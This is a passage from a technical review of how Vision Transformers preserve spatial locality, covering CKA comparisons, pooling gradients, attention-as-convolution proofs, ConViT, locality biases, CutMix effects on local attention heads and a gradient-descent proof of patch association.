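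This only partly supports the design view. By the middle of the network, a patch token already contains whatever the first half of the layers mixed into it, and the residual connection preserves that mixture in later layers as well as it would preserve the original pixels.

Raghu and colleagues also trained ViTs with the residual connections removed from a single block. Measured by CKA, the layers before that block had very little similarity to the layers after it, whereas the layers of a normal ViT are similar throughout. Removing the connections from a middle block lowered performance by 4%. The experiment confirms that residual connections preserve content, but it does not show directly that they preserve the content's location, because it compares whole layers with each other rather than tokens with image regions.

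### Why the pooling choice matters

Raghu and colleagues used CKA to compare final tokens with image patches. ViTs with a [CLS] token localised well, including the largest, ViT-H/14. In the last layer of a ResNet, by contrast, a feature at one position was about equally similar to patches across a broad part of the image. The ResNet's earlier layers localised better, though still less clearly than the ViTs.

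The convolutional ResNet localises less well than the ViT, despite the ViT's global attention, partly because the ResNet averages all positions to produce a label, whereas the ViT reads [CLS]. A ViT with average pooling also localised much less well than the [CLS] models, and it differed from them only in its pooling and initial learning rate.

The gradients that reach the final patch tokens differ between the two designs. Let $z_i$ be the final token of patch $i$, $N$ the number of patches and $w_c$ the classifier's weights for class $c$. Leaving out constants and the final normalisation,

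$$\text{average pooling:}\quad S_c=\frac1N\sum_i w_c\cdot z_i,\qquad \frac{\partial S_c}{\partial z_i}=\frac{w_c}{N},$$

$$\text{[CLS] token:}\quad S_c=w_c\cdot z_{\mathrm{CLS}},\qquad \frac{\partial S_c}{\partial z_i}=0.$$

With average pooling, training pushes every final token to carry evidence for the class, even a token whose patch shows only sky. That patch's pixels lack the evidence, but attention can bring it in from the rest of the image. With a [CLS] token, the final patch tokens have no effect on the loss. Earlier patch tokens affect it because [CLS] draws on them, directly or through other tokens, but each can still represent a different region.

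Raghu and colleagues checked this by training linear classifiers on one token position at a time, using ten labelled images per class. For the ViT with average pooling, classifiers trained on single tokens from the last layer were nearly as accurate as those trained on all tokens together, which suggests that each token holds much the same global information. Classifiers trained on single patch tokens from the ViT with [CLS] performed poorly. Results for the ResNet were similar to those for the ViT with average pooling.

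The average pooling that makes class activation maps exact also encourages each feature to describe more than its own region, which weakens the link from features to pixels. In a ViT with a [CLS] token, the patch tokens are easier to place in the image, but no simple sum connects them to the score.

### Activation maps and the last layer

CKA compares whole token vectors, so it might hide individual channels that ignore position. In *What do Vision Transformers Learn?*, Ghiasi, Kazemi and colleagues (2022) examined single channels in the MLP's hidden layer, which has 3,072 channels in a Base ViT. They mapped each channel's value at every patch onto the image. One channel in layer 5 responded to gravel. In a photograph of a lizard on a stony road, it was active at almost all the stony patches and inactive at the lizard. Many other maps, including some from deep layers, also roughly separated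 a visible concept from the rest of the image.

Ghiasi and colleagues tested whether a channel's value at each patch depends on the image content of that patch. They selected the images that activated each channel most strongly, blacked out all patches where the channel's value was below 0.5, and then blacked out a growing share of the active patches. If each value depends on its own patch, hiding half of the active patches should leave about half of the activity. Activity fell linearly, as this predicts, in every layer except the last.

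The last layer's maps, by contrast, were fairly uniform, and a channel for shopping carts was active across the whole picture. Ghiasi and colleagues took the classifier trained on [CLS] and applied it to each patch token without retraining. It classified 75.75% of ImageNet images correctly on average across positions and 80.16% at the best position, compared with 84.20% for [CLS]. They describe the last layer as a learned form of global pooling.

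In another test, they kept [CLS] out of the first 11 layers and inserted it only at layer 12, with the same starting value for every image. The network still classified 78.61% of images correctly. The patch tokens had therefore done most of the processing needed for classification without a central store of global information, and a single layer was enough to collect the result.

Ghiasi and colleagues suggest that the last layer mixes all tokens because it treats [CLS] and patch tokens alike. The gradient argument supports this. The loss depends only on the last layer's output for [CLS], so training shapes the shared weights to gather information for that token. The patch tokens pass through the same weights, and the loss does not penalise them for gathering the same information.

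Ghiasi and colleagues point out that these results conflict with those of Raghu and colleagues. The main difficulty is that final patch tokens predicted the label poorly in one paper and well in the other. The CKA findings are easier to reconcile because they only show which patch a token resembles most. The models differed in patch size and training data, and one group trained new classifiers on ten images per class while the other reused a fully trained one. Neither paper isolates the cause. Both found good localisation in the layers just before the last, so those layers are the safer choice for reading a supervised ViT's features as a map. However, Siméoni and colleagues found that long training can weaken local information in very large models.

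The papers also interpret the localisation differently. Ghiasi and colleagues attribute it to learning, because even a first-layer token can draw on the entire image. But all 38 models they visualised were pretrained, so they could not tell what training had added. Huang and colleagues found that tokens in untrained networks already have a strong preference for their own patch.

### Transformers on single pixels

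Nguyen and colleagues tested whether a transformer needs local patches by making every pixel a separate token, with position embeddings that start out random. The network therefore starts with no information about which pixels are neighbours. They compared it with ViTs of the same size that used patches of 2 by 2 pixels, on images small enough to keep the number of tokens manageable.

| Dataset and image size | Model | 2 by 2 patches | Single pixels |
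|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, 32 by 32 | Tiny | 83.6% | 85.1% |
| CIFAR-100, 32 by 32 | Small | 83.7% | 86.4% |
| ImageNet, 28 by 28 | Small | 72.9% | 74.1% |
| ImageNet, 28 by 28 | Base | 75.7% | 76.1% |
| ImageNet, 28 by 28 | Large | 75.6% | 76.9% |

The pixel models did better in every case. They also had a lower error in estimating depth (0.72 against 0.80), a task that depends more on spatial layout. Shrinking the ImageNet photographs to 28 by 28 pixels could already have blended neighbouring pixels, so Nguyen and colleagues repeated the test with images shrunk by copying single pixels. The Base model with patches fell to 70.5%, while the pixel model reached 75.6%.

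The comparison does not hold computation constant. A 28 by 28 image gives 196 patches but 784 pixels, so attention must process 16 times as many pairs. When Nguyen and colleagues fixed the number of tokens, single pixels gave the worst results, because 196 pixels make an image of only 14 by 14. Patches efficiently fit more of a picture into a limited number of tokens. Wang, Yu and colleagues later had the computing power to test full-sized images (*Scaling Laws in Patchification*, 2025). Accuracy kept improving as they reduced the patch size down to single pixels, which gave 50,176 tokens per image. At that patch size, a Base-sized model reached 84.6% on ImageNet.

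A second experiment seems to support the opposite conclusion. Nguyen and colleagues swapped pixels across each image, using the same swaps for every image, before dividing it into the usual tokens of 256 pixels. With 10,000 swaps, accuracy fell from 82.8% to 80.5%. With 25,000, which moved nearly every pixel, it fell to 57.6%, a far greater loss than removing the position embeddings caused.

The permutation argument partly explains the contrast. If a network has one token per pixel and learned position embeddings, a fixed shuffle only renumbers its tokens, so the network could learn from the scrambled images just as well. A network with patches embeds every token with the same matrix. After the shuffle, each token holds pixels from a different set of scattered places, so no single matrix can detect an edge or a texture in all of them. Nguyen and colleagues suspect that the damage comes partly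 from losing useful weight sharing, not only from losing locality.

Accurate classification therefore requires no built-in locality in the input if there are enough tokens. These accuracies do not measure spatial correspondence, however. The pixel models still have residual connections, so each token keeps a direct path from its own pixel to the last layer, but a single pixel carries almost no information about an object. The token must get the rest through attention, and the network must learn which other tokens to attend to. Nguyen and colleagues' pixel models learned to concentrate attention on small groups of pixels in their early layers, more so than the models with patches did.

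## The view that locality should be built in

A transformer needs data to learn which patches to combine. Supporters of built-in locality would give attention a preference for nearby patches before training, then let training weaken that preference where it does not help. They build on the mathematical result that attention, with suitable weights, can compute exactly what a convolution computes.

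### How attention can reproduce a convolution

Cordonnier, Loukas and Jaggi (2019) proved in *On the Relationship between Self-Attention and Convolutional Layers* that an attention layer with $N$ heads and relative position encodings can express any convolution with a kernel $\sqrt N$ pixels wide. A relative encoding depends only on the offset from the pixel the layer is updating to the pixel it attends to. A 3 by 3 kernel needs nine heads, one for each position in the kernel.

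Each head $h$ has an attention centre $\Delta_h$, the offset at which it attends most, and a locality strength $\alpha$, which sets how tightly it concentrates there. The construction sets the ordinary query and key matrices to zero, so the image content has no effect on the scores. They come from the product of two short vectors:

$$r_\delta=(\lVert\delta\rVert^2,\ \delta_1,\ \delta_2),\qquad v_h=-\alpha\,(1,\ -2\Delta_{h,1},\ -2\Delta_{h,2}),$$

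$$v_h\cdot r_\delta=-\alpha\lVert\delta-\Delta_h\rVert^2+\alpha\lVert\Delta_h\rVert^2 .$$

The last term is the same for every pixel $k$, so the softmax cancels it, leaving a Gaussian around the centre. Away from the image's edges, $\alpha=1$ puts about 32% of the weight on the central pixel and 12% on each of its four direct neighbours, while $\alpha=5$ puts 97% on the central pixel. At $\alpha=46$, which Cordonnier and colleagues consider sufficient in 32-bit arithmetic, a direct neighbour gets about $10^{-20}$ of the weight.

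For a 3 by 3 kernel, the nine centres are the offsets from (−1, −1) to (1, 1). Each head then copies a single pixel and multiplies it by its own matrix $W_h$, which combines the head's value matrix with its part of the output projection. The layer adds up the results:

$$y_q=b+\sum_{h=1}^{9}x_{q+\Delta_h}W_h .$$

This is the formula for a 3 by 3 convolution. For example, a filter that detects vertical edges by subtracting the left neighbour from the right one has a weight of 1 for the head centred on the right neighbour, −1 for the head centred on the left one, and 0 for the other seven. The −1 is possible because the entries of $W_h$, unlike attention weights, can be negative.

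The original ViT does not meet some of the theorem's conditions. It uses absolute position embeddings and narrow heads. Each head in a Base ViT has 64 of the model's 768 dimensions, so the theorem covers only convolutions with up to 64 output channels. *Can Vision Transformers Perform Convolution?* (2021) extends the analysis to the attention layers of current ViTs.

Cordonnier and colleagues trained a network of six attention layers with nine heads each on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. They used the position-only scores above and started the centres at random offsets. By the end of training, the centres formed a grid around the query pixel, close to it in the first two layers and partly further out in the later ones. The network classified 93.8% of test images correctly, the same as a ResNet-18, but needed almost six times the computation. Giving the network more freedom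 lowered its accuracy, to 91.8% when it had to learn the position encoding and to 87.1% when attention could also depend on content, probably because the larger model was harder to train. Even then, some heads in the second and third layers attended to one pixel at a fixed offset.

However, the network did not need complete kernels. In a variant whose heads could learn stretched Gaussians, Cordonnier and colleagues removed 15 of the 54 heads, which left five of the six layers unable to express a full 3 by 3 convolution. After some more training, accuracy returned to its earlier 93.4%.

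### ConViT and its gate

d'Ascoli, Touvron and colleagues (2021), in *ConViT*, turned the construction into a starting point that training can leave. Their layer computes one set of attention weights from content and another from position, and each head mixes them with a learned gate $\lambda$:

$$A_{ij}=(1-\sigma(\lambda))\,\mathrm{softmax}_j(q_i\cdot k_j)+\sigma(\lambda)\,\mathrm{softmax}_j(v\cdot r_{ij}),\qquad \sigma(\lambda)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-\lambda}} .$$

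The vectors $v$ and $r_{ij}$ start as in the construction above. The $r_{ij}$ stay fixed, but training can change $v$ and so move or widen the head's focus. The mixing takes place after the softmax because position scores for a sharp focus are large. When d'Ascoli and colleagues added the two kinds of score before the softmax, the position scores outweighed the content scores. The model improved quickly at first but ended up less accurate.

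All gates start at $\lambda=1$, which gives position 73% of the attention and content 27%. Since untrained content attention is almost uniform, each head starts as a convolution plus a small, nearly equal weight on every patch. Lowering $\lambda$ shifts attention from position to content. ConViT uses these layers for the first ten of its 12 blocks and adds the [CLS] token only after them, because [CLS] has no position.

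The comparison model is DeiT, a standard ViT with a training recipe designed for ImageNet alone. d'Ascoli and colleagues trained the Small version of each model on fractions of ImageNet, using more epochs for smaller fractions so that every model processed the same total number of images.

| Share of ImageNet | DeiT-S | ConViT-S | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 34.8% | 47.8% | 13.0 |
| 10% | 48.0% | 59.6% | 11.6 |
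| 30% | 66.1% | 73.7% | 7.6 |
| 50% | 74.6% | 78.2% | 3.6 |
| 100% | 79.9% | 81.4% | 1.5 |

ConViT-S has some advantage in size over DeiT-S, with 27 million parameters against 22 million. The Base versions of both models have 86 million parameters, and ConViT's gain on full ImageNet is only 0.6 points at that size. The gain is 3.2 points when both models have 48 million parameters and nine heads, but that DeiT did worse than the smaller DeiT-S, so its training settings were probably a poor fit.

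d'Ascoli and colleagues also took the 48-million-parameter model apart. With 10% of the data, DeiT reached 47.8% and the full ConViT 59.7%. A version with position attention, but without the convolutional start or trainable gates, reached 54.6%. More than half of the gain therefore came without a local start. Most of it probably reflects direct access to relative positions, although the later entry of [CLS] may also have contributed.

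In another version, they froze the attention of the first ten layers in its convolutional starting state and trained the rest. It reached 54.3% with 10% of the data, well above the fully trained DeiT, and 78.6% with all of it, compared with DeiT's 79.1%. *Structured Initialization for Vision Transformers* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives a possible reason. It proves that a simplified convolutional network loses nothing by keeping its spatial filters fixed if they are varied enough, because the layers that mix channels can combine them into any other filter. The argument relies on the features being highly redundant.

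Zheng and colleagues then built locality into the starting weights alone. They set the initial query and key matrices of an ordinary ViT so that each head first attends to one randomly chosen nearby offset, without adding a gate or position term. This clearly improved accuracy on small and medium-sized datasets such as CIFAR-10, Flowers and Pets. On ImageNet, accuracy was about the same as with standard initialization.

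### How training changes ordinary and gated layers

d'Ascoli and colleagues tracked the mean attention distance, in patch widths, over 300 epochs of training on ImageNet. In DeiT-S it fell in every layer during the first few epochs. It then stayed low in the early layers and gradually rose again in the late ones. In ConViT-S it rose in all ten gated layers, most of all in the first and the last few, but finished below DeiT's level.

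The average share of attention that the gates assigned to position also fell in every gated layer, reaching almost zero in layers 6 to 10. Some heads in layers 1 to 5 continued to rely on position.

Supporters of built-in locality can point out that even ordinary attention becomes more local, but opponents can reply that building locality in is therefore unnecessary. The early drop in DeiT's average attention distance is weak evidence for either side, because an untrained head attends almost uniformly, which gives an average distance of about 7.3 patch widths on a 14 by 14 grid. Neighbouring patches tend to look alike, so a head that learns to attend to similar content will usually lower this average even if it has no preference for nearby patches as such.

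The gates are more informative because they separate position from content. After training, the later gated layers relied little on position, but starting with local attention still helped. In models trained on 100 ImageNet classes, final accuracy rose with both the initial locality strength and the number of gated layers. A later design, Min, Zhao and colleagues' *Peripheral Vision Transformer* (2022), starts training with this difference between layers already in place. It multiplies content attention by a learned function of distance that initially favours nearby patches in the early layers and is almost flat in the late ones.

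### The Locality-Attending Vision Transformer

ConViT's gains are in classification, which does not require patch tokens to describe their own regions. *Locality-Attending Vision Transformer* (Hajimiri, Beizaee and colleagues, 2026) targets segmentation, where a model must label every pixel. The paper makes two changes to a ViT but still trains it only to classify images.

The first is a bonus for nearby patches, which the layer adds to the attention scores before the softmax. For patch $p$ attending to patch $t$, it is

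$$S_{pt}=\alpha_p\exp\!\left(-\frac{(\Delta_{\text{row}})^2}{2\sigma_{p,1}^2}-\frac{(\Delta_{\text{col}})^2}{2\sigma_{p,2}^2}\right),$$

where $\Delta_{\text{row}}$ and $\Delta_{\text{col}}$ are the distances between the two patches. The layer predicts the strength $\alpha_p$ and the two widths from the patch's own query, so they can differ from patch to patch. With $\alpha_p=2$ and widths of 1, the bonus multiplies a patch's weight on itself by 7.4 before normalisation, its weight on a direct neighbour by 3.4, and its weight on a patch three steps away by only 1.02. A strong match in content can still outweigh the bonus. The [CLS] token neither gives nor receives one.

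The second change makes the gradient differ across the final patch tokens, whereas average pooling gives every token the same gradient. Hajimiri and colleagues add an attention step before the classifier, with no learned parameters, in which [CLS] sums the final tokens $z_i$, weighted by their similarity to it. If the attention weights $a_i$ are treated as fixed, the class score is $S_c=w_c\cdot\sum_i a_i z_i$, and its gradient with respect to $z_i$ is $a_i w_c$. Patches that resemble [CLS] therefore get a stronger training signal than unrelated background. Without this step, the bonus in the last layer would get no training signal.

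Hajimiri and colleagues froze each ImageNet-trained model and trained a one-layer classifier on its patch tokens to segment scenes from the ADE20K dataset. The segmentation score is the average overlap between predicted and true regions, out of 100.

| Model | Tiny: segmentation | Tiny: ImageNet | Base: segmentation | Base: ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT | 17.3 | 72.4% | 28.4 | 81.0% |
| With the nearby bonus | 19.0 | 73.2% | 30.3 | 82.0% |
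| With the extra attention step | 21.6 | 73.7% | 29.9 | 82.2% |
| With both | 23.5 | 73.9% | 32.6 | 82.3% |

Both changes together also raised segmentation scores on two other datasets, by 4.9 and 5.9 points for the Tiny model and by 2.3 and 3.2 for the Base model. But only the nearby bonus adds locality to attention, and it contributed much less than the gradient change in Tiny and about the same amount in Base. The benefit also depends on the architecture. Swin, which already confines attention to small windows, gained about 1 point on ADE20K, and GCViT, another windowed transformer, gained nothing.

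On the same test, ConViT's Base version scored only 23.1 on ADE20K, 5.3 points below the plain ViT, even though it classified ImageNet better, at 82.3%. It was also worse on COCO Stuff but better on PASCAL Context. Hajimiri and colleagues used existing weights for ConViT, so differences in training may explain part of the gap. Still, initializing attention to act like convolution evidently does not guarantee that the final patch tokens will be useful for locating things.

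In the plain Base ViT, the cosine similarity between patch tokens and [CLS] rose with depth. In the modified Base model, it stayed much lower, and neighbouring patches resembled each other more than in the plain ViT. The modified model's patch tokens therefore kept more information specific to their part of the image.

### Whether the benefit disappears with enough data

The usual reply is that building in locality helps most when data are scarce, because a network can learn whatever locality it needs from a large dataset. ConViT's gains fit this closely, falling from 13 points to 1.5 as the training set grows twentyfold. The Locality-Attending ViT's gains also fit closely. Its Base model gained about 5 points in classification on mini-ImageNet and CIFAR-100, which have 50,000 training images each, but 1.3 on the full ImageNet.

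*Spatial Priors via Space Filling Curves* (Candogan, Afzal and colleagues, 2026) provides a further test of built-in locality. Its method, VIOLIN, numbers the patches along several winding paths through the image and scales down the attention score between two patches according to their distance along these paths. In ImageNet training, VIOLIN added 0.8 accuracy points to DeiT-Tiny, 0.9 to DeiT-Small and 0.1 to DeiT-Base. About half of the gains for DeiT-Tiny and DeiT-Small came from a switch to average pooling.

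When Candogan and colleagues instead added the method to pretrained models and fine-tuned them on 19 tasks with 1,000 examples each, DeiT-Base gained 2.6 points on average. A model with 632 million parameters still gained 1.4. Pretraining therefore does not remove the benefit when the new task has little data.

DeiT-Base gained the most, 4.9 points, on tasks about spatial structure, such as counting objects or judging their orientation. Candogan and colleagues credit their combination of several paths, but a single path gave 4.6 points. Swin's position biases, which are learned numbers for each offset between patches and need not favour nearby ones, also gave 4.6 points. As in the ConViT experiment, much of the apparent benefit of locality may come from better information about relative position.

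The reply that more data can replace built-in locality remains largely untested for segmentation. The Locality-Attending ViT gained 4.2 points on ADE20K at Base size even after training on all of ImageNet, more than three times its gain in classification. Hajimiri and colleagues did not measure segmentation after training on smaller datasets, so their results do not show whether this gain shrinks with more data. They also lacked the computing power to test models on the scale of CLIP. More data is not the only alternative to built-in locality, since Santiago Toledo and Martínez obtained attention to nearby regions on small datasets by changing the image augmentation.

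## The view that training teaches nearby attention

An ordinary ViT has no built-in preference for nearby patches, yet many trained ViTs contain heads that attend almost only to a patch's surroundings. On this view, training produces these heads when the data or the training task rewards the use of local information. A network that can fit its training images without them may never develop them. Most of the evidence comes from measuring attention distances, so it bears directly on nearby attention but only indirectly on whether features stay tied to image regions.

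### The first measurements

Dosovitskiy and colleagues plotted the attention distance of every head, averaged over 128 images, in a ViT with 16 heads per layer. In the lowest layers, some heads attended to most of the image, while others attended only to a small region at or near the query patch. Attention distance increased with depth, and in the second half of the network most heads attended widely.

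Dosovitskiy and colleagues also examined hybrid models, in which a ResNet processes the image before the transformer does. Strongly local heads were less pronounced in these models. They suggest that these heads may serve the same function as early convolutional layers. If so, attention becomes local when the network needs it to combine neighbouring pixels, and less so when convolution has already done this.

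The same paper showed that larger models need more data. The table gives ImageNet accuracy after pre-training on each dataset and then fine-tuning on ImageNet. The number after the slash is the patch width in pixels.

| Pre-training data | Base/32 | Base/16 | Large/16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, 1.3 million images | 73.4% | 77.9% | 76.5% |
| ImageNet-21k, 14 million | 81.3% | 84.0% | 85.2% |
| JFT, 303 million | 80.7% | 84.2% | 87.1% |

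When trained on ImageNet alone, the Large model did worse than the Base model with the same patch size, and it benefited fully from its size only when trained on JFT. In a separate test on random subsets of JFT, a Base/32 model was much less accurate than a ResNet-50 after training on 9 million images but more accurate after 90 million. Dosovitskiy and colleagues concluded that with enough data, learning the relevant patterns works at least as well as building them in.

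### Dataset size and local heads

Raghu and colleagues tested whether the amount of data also changes the attention itself. They measured attention distances across 5,000 images in a Large model with 16-pixel patches and a Huge model with 14-pixel patches. After pre-training on JFT, both models had a mix of local and global heads in their two lowest layers and only global heads in their two highest. When trained on ImageNet alone, the same architectures did not learn to attend locally in their lowest layers. These models also classified images much less accurately, so Raghu and colleagues suggested that using local information in the early layers is important for good performance.

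A head with a short attention distance may not compute anything like a convolution. To test whether such heads resemble convolutional layers, Raghu and colleagues sorted the heads of a ViT's first layer by attention distance and used CKA to compare groups of them with the lower layers of a ResNet. The most local heads were the most similar to the ResNet, and the similarity fell steadily as the distance increased.

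However, a Base/32 model did learn local heads from ImageNet alone, so 1.3 million images can be enough. Santiago Toledo and Martínez conclude that the data must be sufficient for the model's capacity. But the comparison does not isolate capacity, because the models also divide the image into different numbers of patches. Base has 86 million parameters and 49 patches, Large has 307 million and 196, and Huge has 632 million and 256. Perhaps a head learns to single out a neighbour more easily when there are fewer patches.

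Raghu and colleagues also saw a link between nearby attention and accuracy, because the Base/32 model performed similarly with and without JFT, while the larger models gained a great deal from it. The contrast is weaker in Dosovitskiy and colleagues' figures, where JFT added 7 points to Base/32 and 11 to Large/16.

It is also unclear how much data large models need to develop local heads, because JFT is more than 200 times the size of ImageNet. When Raghu and colleagues trained a model on only 3% of JFT, about 9 million images, its lower-layer features were very similar to those of a model trained on the full dataset. The higher layers needed much more data. This comparison covers features rather than attention distances, but it suggests that early layers develop with far fewer than 300 million images.

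### The CutMix experiments

Santiago Toledo and Martínez kept the amount of data fixed and varied the training recipe. Their ViT has eight layers with eight heads each and about 2.4 million parameters, less than 1% the size of the Large model. They trained it from scratch on CIFAR-10, on CIFAR-100 and on Tiny-ImageNet. Tiny-ImageNet has 100,000 training images in 200 classes, twice as many images as either CIFAR set. They set aside a fifth of the training images for validation. They chose the patch size to give an 8 by 8 grid on every dataset, which makes the distances comparable.

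The baseline recipe only crops and flips the images. The modern recipe adds three things:

- AutoAugment, a set of colour changes and distortions (on Tiny-ImageNet, simple colour changes replace it)
- label smoothing, which moves a small part of the target from the correct class to the others
- CutMix, which pastes a rectangle from one training image into another.

If $x_A$ and $x_B$ are two images with labels $y_A$ and $y_B$, CutMix trains the network on

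$$\tilde x=M\odot x_A+(1-M)\odot x_B,\qquad \tilde y=\lambda\,y_A+(1-\lambda)\,y_B .$$

The mask $M$ is 0 inside the rectangle and 1 outside it, $\odot$ multiplies pixel by pixel, and $\lambda$ is the share of the area that still shows $x_A$. For example, if a piece of a dog photograph covers a 4-by-4 block of the 64 patches in a cat photograph, the target is 75% cat and 25% dog. Santiago Toledo and Martínez applied CutMix to each batch of images with 60% probability and chose the rectangle's size at random.

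The modern recipe raised accuracy on all three datasets and lowered the attention distance of the most local head. A head with uniform attention has an attention distance of about 0.42 on this grid.

| Dataset | Accuracy, baseline | Accuracy, modern | Shortest distance, baseline | Shortest distance, modern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 78.5% | 84.8% | 0.317 | 0.199 |
| CIFAR-100 | 48.5% | 63.4% | 0.316 | 0.008 |
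| Tiny-ImageNet | 34.9% | 41.9% | 0.301 | 0.244 |

The effect was large only on CIFAR-100, where the baseline recipe produced diffuse attention in every layer. The modern recipe made attention in the first layer strongly local, and attention distance generally rose with depth until the last layers resembled those of the baseline.

To find the cause, Santiago Toledo and Martínez trained on CIFAR-100 with all eight combinations of the three additions.

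| Additions to the baseline | Accuracy | Shortest distance | Lowest entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48.5% | 0.316 | 0.551 |
| Label smoothing | 49.2% | 0.315 | 0.635 |
| AutoAugment | 55.2% | 0.254 | 0.763 |
| AutoAugment and label smoothing | 55.6% | 0.210 | 0.644 |
| CutMix | 55.1% | 0.021 | 0.096 |
| CutMix and label smoothing | 55.1% | 0.024 | 0.106 |
| CutMix and AutoAugment | 60.3% | 0.009 | 0.054 |
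| All three | 63.4% | 0.008 | 0.047 |

The shortest distance was at most 0.024 in every run with CutMix and at least 0.210 in every run without it. AutoAugment alone improved accuracy as much as CutMix alone but produced no local heads. In this small model, therefore, better classification did not depend on nearby attention, which weakens the link Raghu and colleagues proposed.

Santiago Toledo and Martínez conclude that AutoAugment and label smoothing have no independent effect on locality. But AutoAugment may have a small effect, since the shortest distance in the table fell when it was added, both without CutMix (from 0.316 to 0.254) and with it (from 0.021 to 0.009). They trained each combination only once, so these differences could also be due to chance. Chance is a much less plausible explanation for the gap between 0.024 and 0.210.

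The shortest distance, 0.008, comes from a single head out of 64. Adjacent patches are 0.101 apart on this grid, so that head can give other patches at most 0.008/0.101, or about 8%, of its attention on average. At least 92% stays on the patch itself, leaving aside attention to [CLS], which the measure ignores. A head with a distance of 0.024 still keeps at least 76% on the patch itself. These heads gather very little from neighbouring patches and mostly pass on a patch's own content, which should help to keep a token tied to its patch but does not combine neighbours as a convolution does.

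### Why CutMix might have this effect

Santiago Toledo and Martínez attribute the result to the network having to classify images from their parts. A network that relies on the whole image is misled when a quarter of the image shows something else. Early layers that extract useful features from small neighbourhoods are less affected. Yun and colleagues, who invented CutMix, had already reported that the method improves localisation in convolutional networks.

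The mixed label may add to this pressure, since the network has to estimate how much of the area each image covers. Attention that averages over both images early on would make those proportions harder to estimate. Both this and the original explanation are conjectures, because the experiments varied only whether CutMix was used. Santiago Toledo and Martínez name two comparisons that could help test them: Mixup, which blends two whole images, and CutOut, which removes a rectangle without pasting anything in.

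Using CutMix did not always produce strong locality either. The full recipe includes it on every dataset, but the shortest distance on Tiny-ImageNet was 0.244, longer than in the CIFAR-100 runs that used AutoAugment and label smoothing without CutMix. CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 have the same number of images of the same size, so the difference between their distances, 0.199 and 0.008, must come from the pictures, the number of classes or chance. Santiago Toledo and Martínez ran the full set of combinations only on CIFAR-100, and they caution that larger models need separate tests. They stopped each run after 20 epochs without improvement in validation accuracy (30 on Tiny-ImageNet), so training time may also have differed between recipes.

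### Whether CutMix explains the conflict over ImageNet

The large models that Raghu and colleagues studied learned no local heads from ImageNet. But in the ConViT experiments, the attention distance of an ordinary DeiT-S trained on the same dataset fell quickly and stayed short in the early layers. CutMix could account for the difference. Santiago Toledo and Martínez report that DeiT's recipe includes it, and Dosovitskiy and colleagues do not list it among their ImageNet training settings for the original ViT.

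Neither group tested this inference, which assumes that each used the usual training recipe for its model. Model size is an equally plausible explanation. DeiT-S has only 22 million parameters, and the Base/32 model of Raghu and colleagues also learned local heads from ImageNet, presumably without CutMix. The measurements also differ, because the ConViT paper averaged the distance over all heads in a layer, and that average can fall without any one head becoming strictly local. Training a Large model on ImageNet with and without CutMix, and changing nothing else, would separate the two explanations.

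### A proof that gradient descent can find the structure

These experiments show when local heads appear but not how training produces them. In *Vision Transformers provably learn spatial structure* (2022), Jelassi, Sander and Li proved for a simplified case that a model learns which patches belong together when trained by gradient descent, the standard method of adjusting weights step by step to reduce the loss.

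Their artificial images have $D$ patches, divided into fixed sets of $C$ patches each. An image has a label $y$ of $+1$ or $-1$. One set, chosen at random for each image, carries the signal, and every patch $X_j$ in it contains the same feature $w^*$ with the sign of the label:

$$X_j=y\,w^*+\xi_j .$$

The term $\xi_j$ is random noise. In all other sets, a patch usually contains only noise, but with a small probability it also contains $+w^*$ or $-w^*$, each equally likely. These stray features outnumber the real signal. The correct label is the sign in the one set whose patches all have the same sign.

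The network has a single attention layer with one head, and its attention depends only on position. It trains a table of scores $A_{ij}$ for every pair of positions, the same for all images, and a vector $v$ that detects the feature:

$$F(X)=\sum_{i=1}^{D}\sigma\Big(D\sum_{j=1}^{D}S_{ij}\,\langle v,X_j\rangle\Big),\qquad S_{ij}=\frac{e^{A_{ij}/\sqrt d}}{\sum_r e^{A_{ir}/\sqrt d}} .$$

Here $d$ is the length of a patch vector, and $\sigma(x)=x^p+\nu x$, where $p$ is an odd power of at least 3 and $\nu$ is a small constant.

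A small example with 16 patches in four sets of four shows why grouping helps. The signal set contains four features of $+1$, and each of the other sets happens to contain two features of $-1$. A simple count gives $4-6=-2$, which has the wrong sign. Uniform attention also gives the wrong sign, because every position receives this same total. Suppose instead that each position attends equally to the patches in its own set, and that $p=3$. Leaving out constant factors and the small linear term, the four positions in the signal set contribute $4\times4^3=256$ and the other twelve contribute $12\times(-2)^3=-96$. The sum is 160, which gives the correct label. Cubing increases the relative weight of sets whose features agree, but this helps only if attention has grouped the right patches.

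Jelassi and colleagues say that a model has learned patch association if, for every position, the $C$ highest-scoring positions are exactly those in its own set. They proved that a transformer can classify almost perfectly without learning patch association, even when its highest scores all fall outside the right set. Gradient descent nevertheless learns both patch association and the correct labels, with high probability and from a number of examples that grows only polynomially with $d$.

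Training passes through three phases. First, the vector $v$ aligns with the feature $w^*$, so the model counts features and often gets the label wrong. The attention scores then change. Moving weight to another patch in the signal set always adds a feature with the correct sign, while features in other sets have the wrong sign half the time and tend to cancel. Scores within sets therefore grow much faster than scores between them. Once attention groups the patches by set, $v$ grows again and the error falls towards zero.

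Another theorem concerns new tasks with the same sets but a different feature. If the learned attention stays fixed, the number of new examples needed grows only with a power of $\log D$, while a method without information about the sets needs a number that grows with a power of $D$. This fits the idea that pre-training can supply the locality that convolution has from the start.

### What the proof leaves out

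The theorem's proof is the same whether the sets consist of neighbouring patches or of patches scattered over the image. Jelassi and colleagues illustrated this by cutting CIFAR-100 images into squares and rearranging them in the same way in every image. When the squares were small, the accuracy of ResNet-18 and VGG-19 dropped sharply, but a ViT's accuracy stayed the same, as the permutation argument predicts. The ViT's position embeddings showed a local pattern only when Jelassi and colleagues put the positions back in their original order. The ViT had learned which positions go together. In ordinary photographs these are mostly neighbours, so the resulting attention is local.

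The proof also depends on structure in the images. In a counterexample, Jelassi and colleagues filled the patches with independent random numbers and labelled the images with a small convolutional network. A one-layer ViT predicted the labels well, but its position embeddings did not reflect the convolution's neighbourhoods. Labels that follow a local rule are therefore not enough to make a transformer learn local structure.

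Real ViTs have many layers and heads, and their attention depends on content as well as position. A Tiny ViT with purely positional attention still reached 68.9% on ImageNet, only three points below the ordinary version's 71.9%. But real neighbourhoods overlap, unlike the sets in the proof, and the theorem does not predict how many photographs a model of a given size needs. The theorem shows that training can find spatial structure, but it does not explain why the large models of Raghu and colleagues failed to find it.

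### Local heads under six training methods

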